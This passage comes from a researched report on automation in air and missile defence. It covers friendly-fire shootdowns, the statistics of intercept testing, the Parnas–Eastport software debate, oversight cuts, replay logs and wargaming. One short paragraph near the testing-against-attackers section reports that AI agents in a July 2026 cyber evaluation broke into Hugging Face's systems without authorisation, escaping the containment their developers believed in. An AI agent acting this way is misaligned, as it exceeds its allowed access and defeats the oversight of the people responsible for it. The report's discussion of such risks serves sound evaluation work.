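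Commanders had told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people would get a second look at each target. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready".

On the night of the accident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the false target and found the F/A-18 instead.

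An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and suspects the crew did not know they were shooting at an aircraft. The officer gave the order that led to the launch, but he could easily have misunderstood its effect. A control that showed "ready means fire" while the system was in automatic mode might have prevented the mistake without changing the tracking software.

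The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but Hawley warns that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. No more ballistic missiles arrived during the campaign, so the restriction was never tested against one.

### Why a rare error made up so many of the shots

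The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

These figures show the problem of rare threats described earlier. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but because it had so few missiles to shoot at, two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* puts the share at 25 per cent of 12 engagements, but it counts an incident in which Patriot did not fire and its radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

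The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this problem, and the panel said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

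### Hawley on Patriot crews

Hawley's explanation of the 2003 shootdowns starts with the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. He worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft could be at that altitude, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft that may be hard for its software to classify. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

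That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with Scud missiles were too fast and complex for people to control each step. Despite the failure at Dhahran, the Army emerged from the war with great confidence in automatic mode. There were informal reports that Patriot had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning of the dangers of relying on such a system, but the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

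After the 2003 accidents, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's head of air defence artillery, asked for a study of the problem. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". He told Hawley's laboratory that the crews' work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. In training, the Army had rewarded crews for completing standard drills, which gave them little practice in deciding when the software was wrong. He also says officials considered the requirement for human control met if someone was sitting at the console. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in.

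Some of this rests on Hawley's recollections, and he has an interest in showing that his early warnings were right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. By 2017 the Army had added false alarms to its training and taught crews how to check the software's classifications. Hawley reports that the training was still not much longer and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

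He accepts that the software needs a good deal of freedom during a mass missile attack, which can overwhelm operators, so he does not conclude that people should approve every shot. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when they can rely on the software and when they need to look more closely.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Iranian authorities had left the country's airspace open to civilian flights.

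In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board said that the crew of a Tor, a Russian-made mobile missile system, had moved their vehicle and failed to realign it with north. The radar could still detect the airliner and measure its distance, but the direction it displayed was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner had just left Tehran's main airport, but it appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west.

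The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules did not allow him to fire without approval, but he launched the first missile less than a minute after detecting the aircraft and a second about 30 seconds later.

According to the Iranian account, the operator did not follow a procedure that would have prevented the shootdown. The account does not properly explain why he broke the rule, why the alignment error went unnoticed or why officials let airliners fly past a unit on high alert. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It blamed senior Iranian officials as well as the operator, and criticised Iran for providing little evidence to support its account. Outsiders have not been able to examine the launcher or question its crew, so they cannot verify Iran's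 claim that it was misaligned.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and anti-ship missiles that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more missiles.

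Several systems that should have identified the jets were unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's IFF equipment had repeatedly failed in different ways. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

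The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) attributes this to a change of shift. Some of the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. When a ship's own IFF equipment has failed, a missing reply does not help the crew distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

The Navy's investigators still placed most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also found that sailors throughout the crew missed warning signs and relied too heavily on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they concluded people across the group of ships had enough information and time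 to prevent the mistake.

The power to stop firing was also of little use. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The two launches were about a minute apart, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet. The investigators said the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the second shot.

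U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification partly to too little training together. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, TWZ reports. A Navy officer told reporters the cruiser's IFF problem also affected other ships, and another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

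### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official US statement, says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot the jets down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. It does not identify the weapon or explain the mistake.

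The phrase "air defenses" can cover fighter aircraft as well as missile batteries on the ground. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, unnamed people familiar with the matter said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, and that a missile from the ground was no longer the leading theory. Central Command declined to comment. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that one pilot fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The newspaper cited three people familiar with initial reports, and TWZ could not confirm their account.

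New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) links the shootdown to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. The article mentions the reports about a fighter but says the "general consensus" pointed to a Patriot battery. It offers no evidence that AI played a part and concedes that the cause may never be known.

If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the case provides little evidence about automated ground defences. It would raise other questions, such as whether the F-15Es were sending IFF replies, whether the pilot queried them and why nobody stopped him after the first shot. 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0*, a later article on the F-15E's combat record, described the incident as still under investigation. Neither government appears to have published a final report by early December 2026.

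### The cases side by side

The table treats the two Patriot shootdowns separately because they had different causes.

| Case | Machine error | Human error | Missing information | Time to decide | Authority to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 (1988) | Altitude correct; track number possibly reassigned without warning | Crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending | A direct display of climb or descent | About 4 minutes | Captain |
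| Tornado (2003) | Software classified an aircraft as a missile; transponder failed | Overly broad criteria; training to trust the system | Wider air picture; warning of the transponder fault | About 1 minute | Battery crew, in self-defence |
| Navy F/A-18 (2003) | False missile track | Officer did not realise that "ready" would cause a launch | A clear sign that batteries would fire automatically | No public figure | Battalion officer, who did not intend to fire |
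| Flight 752 (2020), by Iran's account | Wrong direction after misalignment | Crew did not realign the launcher; operator broke the rule | Reply from the command centre | Under 1 minute | Operator had none without approval |
| USS Gettysburg (2024) | IFF and data-link faults | Captain misjudged the tracks; others did not correct him | Knowledge that IFF had failed | Enough, according to investigators | Captain |
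| F-15Es (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Bad or missing identification data played a part in all five cases with a known or claimed explanation. Time pressure varied much more between cases. The crew of Vincennes had about four times as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado, and still misread the aircraft's altitude.

### Did automation cause the errors?

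The two Patriot cases are the best evidence for this reading. Software created the false alarm in both, and in the second it also launched the interceptor without a separate order to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision, but they had little information beyond a software label and a failed IFF check.

The other cases fit less well. On Vincennes, the crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the automated reading was correct. The Iranian operator chose to fire after a mistake in setting up his equipment. On Gettysburg, faulty equipment misled the captain, but the Navy's investigators concluded that he should have decided differently with the information available. Keeping a person in the loop did not prevent any of these three shootdowns.

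*Machine Failing* argues more persuasively that software can contribute to an accident even when it works as specified. It attributes this partly to a way of buying software that fixes the requirements early and lets operators try the result only near the end, when changes are expensive. The missing altitude indicator and the long-standing IFF problems fit that explanation, but it does not account for everything, such as the Gettysburg crew's lack of training with the rest of its group.

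### Would better automation have prevented them?

In most cases a technical change might have helped. Vincennes needed an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and an alert when a track number changed. Patriot needed narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, and a check that a second radar could also detect the supposed ballistic missile. The Iranian launcher could have compared its displayed positions with those of known airliners, which would have exposed an error of more than 100 degrees. Gettysburg needed a prominent warning that IFF had failed.

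These changes are mostly displays, fixed rules and equipment checks. None needs machine learning, and a buyer can test each one separately. A learned classifier might have recognised the Tornado from its radar echo, but it could have repeated the mistake if its developers had trained it on the same broad collection of missiles and taught it to treat a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat.

Modern equipment does not guarantee correct identification either. Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, with far better sensors and networking than Vincennes had in 1988. A ship that combines more sources of data can identify aircraft more reliably when all the sources work. But it also has more sources that can fail, and its crew may not notice the resulting errors unless the screen shows which sources have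 failed.

Even a sensible fix can introduce a new error, as the standby rule for Patriot launchers did, so evaluators need to test the corrected system with its crew, not just check that the old fault is gone.

### What the record leaves out

These cases cannot show how often automated defences make mistakes. There are too few of them, they span almost four decades, and US forces fired in four of the six shootdowns in the table. No public source gives the number of times comparable systems tracked friendly aircraft and correctly held fire.

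Even the well-documented cases are only partly public. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the Navy removed names, disciplinary measures and many of the conclusions from its report on Gettysburg. Investigators may also have reasons to look harder at some causes than others. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards tend to avoid questioning senior officials' purchasing decisions. The Fogarty report mentions the captain of Vincennes more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the main contractor for the ship's Aegis combat system.

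Nobody has published a count of the errors that people or software prevented. Suppose software wrongly recommends firing at friendly aircraft 100 times, and operators stop 95 of those shots. Investigators examine the other five and find that an operator accepted bad advice in each case. Human supervision would look useless from those five reports alone, although it prevented 95 per cent of the mistakes. The same bias can hide cases in which software corrected a person. The register of near misses in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would begin to fill this gap if crews reported the shots they stopped as well as the ones they nearly fired.

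## Testing the system before it is trusted

Testing could have exposed several of the faults described so far, such as Patriot's clock error, before anyone died. An evaluator needs a series of tests, each able to catch faults that the earlier ones miss.

### From components to limited use

Component tests come first because they are cheap and engineers can repeat them thousands of times. Engineers can feed a tracker recorded measurements with known answers, or leave a clock running for weeks. But these tests miss faults that arise between components, such as one program misreading the error estimate that another attaches to a track.

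To test the components together, testers often send simulated sensor data to the real computers of a radar or battery, so they can stage a raid of 100 missiles without launching any. Crews then work through simulated raids in which evaluators have planted errors. Live firings come next, and they test the simulator as well as the weapon because testers can compare the simulated data with real radar echoes, heat and debris.

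Testers can also combine these stages. In June 2025 the Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a real target that imitated an ICBM, and GMD used the data to simulate an intercept. The example comes from *Missile Defense System*, a chapter of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) by the Pentagon's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

The last stage before full service is limited use. The software can first run in "shadow mode", receiving live data from a working battery and recording what it would have done, with no link to the launchers. Testers can then find out, without harming anyone, if it would have fired at an airliner. Next, a commander can let it advise the crew, and later permit automatic fire within narrow limits.

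Testers must repeat some of this work after every software change. With conventional code, engineers can often show which parts a change could affect and concentrate on those. Retraining a neural network can change its output for any input, so testers need to repeat the whole set of tests, including those with threats the developers have never seen.

AI also makes software changes more frequent by helping to write the code. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026), Harper reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers must record which models and versions they used. But GMD has averaged less than one intercept test a year, so if its software changed every month, most versions would never be tested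 against a live target.

### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose a system passes 20 live tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 14 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20. At 95 per cent confidence, the testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. For n tests without a failure, the general formula is:

highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

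| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a system passes all 20 of its tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 14 per cent. One failure in the 20 raises that limit to 22 per cent. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, testers would need 299 tests with no failures, or 473 with one.

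Running 299 GMD intercept tests would cost $60 billion to $90 billion, at the American Physical Society panel's estimate of $200 million to $300 million per test, and would take more than three centuries at the past rate. GMD's record of 11 successes in 20 tests is consistent with a true success rate between 32 and 77 per cent. Even that range depends on treating the 20 tests as trials of one system, although the interceptors and targets changed over more than two decades.

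Measuring rare errors takes far more evidence. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. To show that a new system has a lower rate, testers would need to observe about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistaken decision to fire. They could not fly that many in a trial, but they could observe them by running the system in shadow mode on ordinary air traffic. However, peacetime traffic would include few damaged aircraft returning from combat, so the result would not fully apply in war.

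All these figures assume that the tests resemble the attack. Suppose that half the missiles in an attack behave in a way that no test has covered. The defence might fail against all of them, so 20 successful tests would leave a possible overall failure rate of 57 per cent. Increasing the number of tests to 299 would lower that rate only to about 50 per cent. Adding five successful tests of the uncovered behaviour to the original 20 would lower it to roughly 30 per cent.

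### Where simulation misleads

Nobody can afford hundreds of live intercept tests, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent, but only for the attack that was simulated.

If designers assume that decoys cool faster than warheads, and build that assumption into both the classifier and the simulator, the classifier will pass nearly every simulated test. It could still fail against a real decoy that cools as slowly as a warhead. More runs in the same simulator would make the result look more certain without revealing the mistake.

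Live firings can expose a bad simulator if the team records the simulator's predictions beforehand. If the simulator predicts a 95 per cent success rate and three of ten interceptors miss, it is probably wrong, because three or more misses would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Comparing predicted and measured track errors, timing and miss distances reveals more, because these can differ badly even when the interceptor succeeds.

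A separate organisation should then judge whether the model is good enough for a particular use. The Pentagon calls this accreditation. DOT&E says that independent accreditation of the Missile Defense Agency's models has sped up but that "significant gaps remain". Patriot, for example, has no accredited model, and nobody has validated the models of debris from an intercept, which can make the next missile harder to find.

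DOT&E also recommends "parametric" threats, simulated missiles whose properties testers can vary step by step. These make it easier to include missiles that the designers consider unlikely, but testers still have to think of varying the right property.

### Parnas and the Eastport group

The best-known argument about testing missile defence software comes from David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for Navy aircraft. In 1983, President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Parnas joined an official panel on its computing needs and resigned in June 1985. His paper *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explained why he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy.

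Parnas starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that safely carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will almost certainly carry 15, because small changes in the load have small effects. A program can follow different instructions for each case, so success against 10 missiles and 20 missiles does not guarantee success against 15. Programmers therefore rely on trial and error, correcting faults as people use the software.

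SDI's designers could not know the properties of enemy missiles and decoys, or which parts of the network would survive an attack. They could not test the software under realistic conditions, and the war would be too short for repairs. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He meant that nobody would have good grounds to trust the software, not that it was certain to fail.

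Parnas also rejected mathematical proof and AI as possible solutions. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, and nobody could specify an unknown attack. The AI of the time often copied rules used by human experts. Parnas considered such programs unpredictable and doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

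*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This answers the claim that verification is impossible in principle, but the specification is still missing. According to The New York Times (1985), the programme's managers argued that simulation could provide realistic tests. Parnas's objection applies to the simulator too, because its designers would also have to guess how the enemy would attack.

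The panel Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave a more detailed reply in December 1985. It concluded in *Summer Study 1985* that technology available within several years could produce the software. The panel agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that no full-scale test was possible short of war, and that neither AI nor mathematical proof would be enough. It disagreed with him about whether testing the parts could show how the whole system would perform.

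The Eastport group thought a missile defence system could be tested if its parts depended little on one another. Contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first, treating the software as an addition that would make up less than 5 per cent of the total cost. The group wanted to design all three together and let small groups of satellites act mostly on their own data. It found that close coordination across the whole system would, in some cases, improve performance by only about 20 per cent, so giving up that improvement seemed reasonable to make the system easier to test.

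The group compared this with testing offensive missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit theirs in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. This estimate is imprecise, since 20 tests with that result are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The group also recommended using several simulators with independent checks and feeding simulated attacks into deployed equipment.

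This approach reduces the risk that a fault in one part will disable the rest, but it does not protect against a fault that every part shares. Patriot batteries running the same software all had the clock error that caused the failure at Dhahran. Having different teams write separate versions of the software may help less than hoped. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 independently written versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

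The two sides also assumed different aims. Parnas judged the software by Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which required extremely high confidence. The Eastport group expected early versions only to make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. Two of its members, Cohen and Seitz, later complained in *Star Wars Software* that Parnas was responding to his own concerns instead of their report. An unreliable defence may still make an attacker hesitate, but a government cannot safely rely on it to protect its cities.

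The dispute continued after the report. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure of the defence. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supported SDI, called the office's main assertions incorrect in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*.

### What has changed since 1985

Mathematical proof now works on much larger programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. In missile defence, such proofs could show that a launcher never fires while its safety switch is off, or that one program cannot alter another's data. Engineers can state these requirements exactly, but they still cannot write an exact specification for recognising a decoy that nobody has seen.

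The other large change is that some defences have been used repeatedly in combat. Engineers have been able to correct Patriot and Iron Dome in response to real use, which Parnas considered essential. GMD has never been fired at an enemy missile. His argument is therefore much weaker for defences against rockets and shorter-range missiles than for a shield against nuclear attack, where there might be no chance to correct faults after the first real use.

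Machine learning does not need an expert who can state the rules, but Parnas's complaint about programs whose failures are hard to predict applies to it too. Recording every engagement and automatically testing changes against the recordings can reveal many such failures, if the recordings contain similar cases.

### What the testing office and GAO report

DOT&E still ranks representing threats realistically first among the five main challenges in assessing US missile defences. It has warned since fiscal year 2021 that enemies are developing missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency can produce matching targets and computer models. Flight tests have covered too few kinds of countermeasure and too few large raids. Many were designed to demonstrate one new capability, which makes them less useful for judging how the system would perform in war.

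The agency also stopped funding a detailed digital simulation of the whole system in fiscal 2024 and did not resume funding in 2025. DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. There are too few live tests to replace the simulation.

Some of the testing problems are practical. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked resources for future flight tests. The agency has since secured money for one ship to support those tests and part of the money for a second, but the ships will not be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031. Delays were already common, with only 37 per cent of the agency's tests taking place on schedule over the decade to 2020, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* (2020).

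DOT&E's missile defence chapter does not mention AI, so it provides no independent support for the companies' AI claims described earlier and no evidence that their products fail.

The office also has fewer people to investigate such claims. In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September. The reorganisation abolished one directorate that covered missile defence and another that covered emerging technologies, but the office created new units for space and cyber.

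GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled, so the fall is not entirely a loss of scrutiny. But Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) says that some remaining staff now oversee programmes outside their expertise. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

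Testing can also start from an unrealistic view of what is ready. GAO (2026) found in January that the Pentagon was overestimating the readiness of some parts of its new missile-tracking satellites, which caused unplanned work and delays. In a separate report on testing policy, GAO recommended involving testers and users earlier and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

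The Missile Defense Agency is trying to test more often. Its director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, has promised Congress operationally realistic flight tests for Golden Dome. Few figures from Golden Dome's 2026 tests are public.

### Why interception rates do not isolate AI

Combat is more realistic than testing, but a high interception rate does not show what AI contributed. The rate depends on which missiles the enemy fires, which threats the defence counts and how many interceptors it uses. Radars, older software and crews also contribute to every successful intercept.

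Suppose a defence stops 95 per cent of an enemy's old missiles and 60 per cent of its new ones. If half the missiles in one attack are new, the defence stops about 78 per cent overall. If the enemy runs short of new missiles and they make up only a tenth of the next attack, the rate rises to about 92 per cent, even though the defence has not changed. Someone who had installed AI between the two attacks might wrongly credit it with the improvement. Firing two interceptors at each missile instead of one could also raise the rate, whether or not the AI helped.

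The public evidence from the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 is not enough to separate these causes. DOT&E says that THAAD demonstrated capability against Iranian missiles and that Patriot showed "some capability" against a salvo aimed at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. It gives no interception rates, and it cannot assess Patriot properly because it does not have access to the Army's data. An overall interception rate from the 2026 war with Iran would not be enough to separate the causes either, because crews, tactics and equipment may all have changed since 2025.

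Analysts could make a fairer comparison by replaying the same recorded sensor data through the software with and without its AI component, then counting missed threats, false alarms and seconds saved. Replay works less well for testing the choice of interceptors, because a different shot would have changed what happened next. For that, analysts need a simulator checked against the recorded battle.

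Combat experience can also prompt quick changes that nobody has properly tested. DOT&E says the agency has updated THAAD's hardware and software in response to real events and that these updates should undergo operational testing. Success with the earlier version does not prove that the updated one is safe.

### Testing against an attacker

The formula for a run of successes does not apply to a deliberate attack on the software. It holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones, but an attacker looks for cases where the software fails. A classifier that has passed 299 random tests may still have a weakness that a skilled team can find and exploit every time.

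An enemy could try to insert false sensor data, alter training examples or tamper with a software update. Evaluators should trace where the data came from and check that each update is the version the developer approved. They should also test whether the crew notices corrupted data and can continue without it.

US testers generally check a system's cyber defences in two stages. They first examine the system with its operators' help, then have a team act as the attacker to see how far it can disrupt the mission. In July 2025, they examined the early-warning radar at Fylingdales in Britain for weaknesses that an insider or someone nearby could exploit. But the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, says nobody has rigorously tested the connected US missile defence system against cyber-attack in realistic conditions. Delays and unavailable equipment have repeatedly reduced the scope of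 such tests.

Language-model agents would add another risk, because they could take actions that nobody authorised. These agents use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as the military planning that Scale AI promotes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation.

That incident shows that an agent with access to tools may exceed its instructions, and that developers can wrongly believe they have contained it. It does not show how often an agent would do so in a missile defence network, and it provides little evidence about a tracker or classifier that has no such tools. If a buyer connects an agent to such a network, separate software should prevent it from sending firing orders or changing engagement limits, and testers should try to bypass that software.

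### Logs that allow a replay

After a mistake, investigators need to reconstruct what the software did with the information it had. *Decisions without deciders*, an opinion article in The Space Review, recommends recording what the system observed and its confidence level, the options it considered and their scores, and the version of the model in use. It warns against relying on an explanation that a second model writes afterwards, because the explanation may be plausible but false.

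For missile defence, the log should also record what the operator saw, which limits were in force, who had engagement authority and when each action occurred. On Vincennes, such a record might have settled whether a reassigned track number misled the crew. The battery has to send copies of the log elsewhere or store them in a protected recorder, so that the evidence survives if a missile destroys the battery.

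An evaluator can test the log before accepting the system by giving a separate team the records of an exercise and asking it to reproduce each recommendation. If the software uses random choices, the log must contain enough information to repeat them. If the team cannot explain a planted mistake from the records, an accident investigator probably could not explain a real one.

### When to withdraw the system

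The buyer should decide before deployment what evidence would lead to restrictions or withdrawal. Otherwise, commanders may keep making exceptions for a system they have come to depend on. Suppose evaluators approved a classifier because it wrongly labelled no more than 1 per cent of tracks. If that rate held in use, a check of 200 tracks would find at most two errors on average, and would find six or more less than 2 per cent of the time. Six errors in 200 tracks could therefore trigger a return to human approval for every shot.

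Some events should trigger restrictions the first time they happen, including a recommendation to fire at a known airliner, an untested software version, or missing logs. A new type of enemy missile should at least prompt a review, because the old test results may no longer apply.

Withdrawing the system is also risky, since a town may have no other protection. The crew can often turn off automatic fire, or disconnect a learned classifier, while keeping the radar and launchers in use. They need to practise this, and the previous software version must be ready to reload. The authority to order a full or partial withdrawal should belong to someone who does not depend on the programme's success and who can act during a war.

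## Wargaming missile defence and the risk of escalation

A test shows how a defence performs against a specified attack. Wargames and large simulations are also used to explore what an enemy might do and how people would respond. Armed forces use them to decide where to put sensors and interceptors, to rehearse crews, and to study how leaders might act in a crisis. AI can help with each of these uses, but it needs different checks for each.

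### Placing sensors and interceptors

Planners choose a layout for missile defences by simulating thousands of attacks on each option and comparing the losses. Software can generate the attacks, varying the launch points, timing and number of missiles, and can search far more layouts than a person could. Which layout performs best in the simulations depends heavily on whether the simulated enemy reacts to it.

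Suppose one battery can protect either of two towns, A worth 10 and B worth 6. The enemy fires one missile. The battery stops 70 per cent of missiles aimed at the town it protects and none aimed at the other. The table shows the expected loss.

| Battery protects | Missile aimed at A | Missile aimed at B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 1.8 |

If the software aims 80 per cent of its simulated missiles at A, the best choice is to protect A, with an average loss of 3.6. Ten thousand runs would confirm that figure, but an enemy who knows the battery is at A would always attack B, for a loss of 6. If the battery is mobile and the enemy cannot find it, the defender does best to choose its position at random, protecting A about 73 per cent of the time. The expected loss is then 4.9 whichever town the enemy attacks.

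*Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) cites research that applies game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent chooses, to siting air defence batteries. A planner can check a recommended layout by having a separate program search for the attack that would do it the most damage. The planner should also rerun the best layouts in a second simulator, because search software is good at finding plans that work only because of a flaw in the first simulator, such as a hill missing from its terrain.

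The US Air Force is building WarMatrix, a system that brings AI into wargaming. Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force official, said it would help the service define what its future equipment must be able to do, as Heckmann (2026) reports in *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*. In one event, players made more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the simulated war, and physics-based models helped determine the outcomes, according to Air Combat Command. Such models can prevent a simulated missile from flying further than its fuel allows, but they cannot ensure that the enemy's plan is realistic.

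### Rehearsing crews

AI could replace the standard drills that Hawley criticised in Patriot training. A program could generate a new raid for each session, combining friendly aircraft returning late, failed data links and false tracks in ways no instructor had scripted. It could also play the enemy, changing the attack as the crew adapts, and summarise recordings of the session for the discussion afterwards.

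A program rewarded for beating the crew may generate attacks that no real missile could fly, so engineers need to check its raids against known speeds and ranges. Crews may also learn the program's patterns of attack instead of the enemy's. A fair comparison would train some crews on standard drills and others on generated raids, then test both groups on unfamiliar raids written by someone else. If one group stops 50 per cent of planted errors and the other 70 per cent, an evaluator would need about 90 planted errors per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Instructors should also check some of the summaries against the recordings, since a summary may omit a near miss, which is what the crew most needs to discuss.

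### US Space Command's planning summit

AI can also help staff write the plans that a wargame tests. In November 2025, US Space Command brought together more than 70 leaders to try this for its 2026 campaign order. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that staff gathered doctrine and manuals for the software to use, four teams tried three AI tools, and people checked the output. Genna Ibsen, an analyst at the command, called this "AI generated, human curated".

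Each team planned from a different viewpoint. Colonel John Gibson said the team that considered how other forces could support Space Command produced the most options. As with the DASH trials, a large number of options is weak evidence of their quality. Oxford's account does not report how many errors staff found or how much time they saved. The teams also switched tools on the second day, when they knew the task better, which gave the later tool an advantage. A stronger check would have another group write the same plan without AI and have experienced planners judge both plans without knowing which one used AI.

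### An Arctic crisis game, step by step

George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in November 2025 that shows how AI can play the opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes it in detail. The game concerned a crisis at sea, but a missile defence game would need the same parts.

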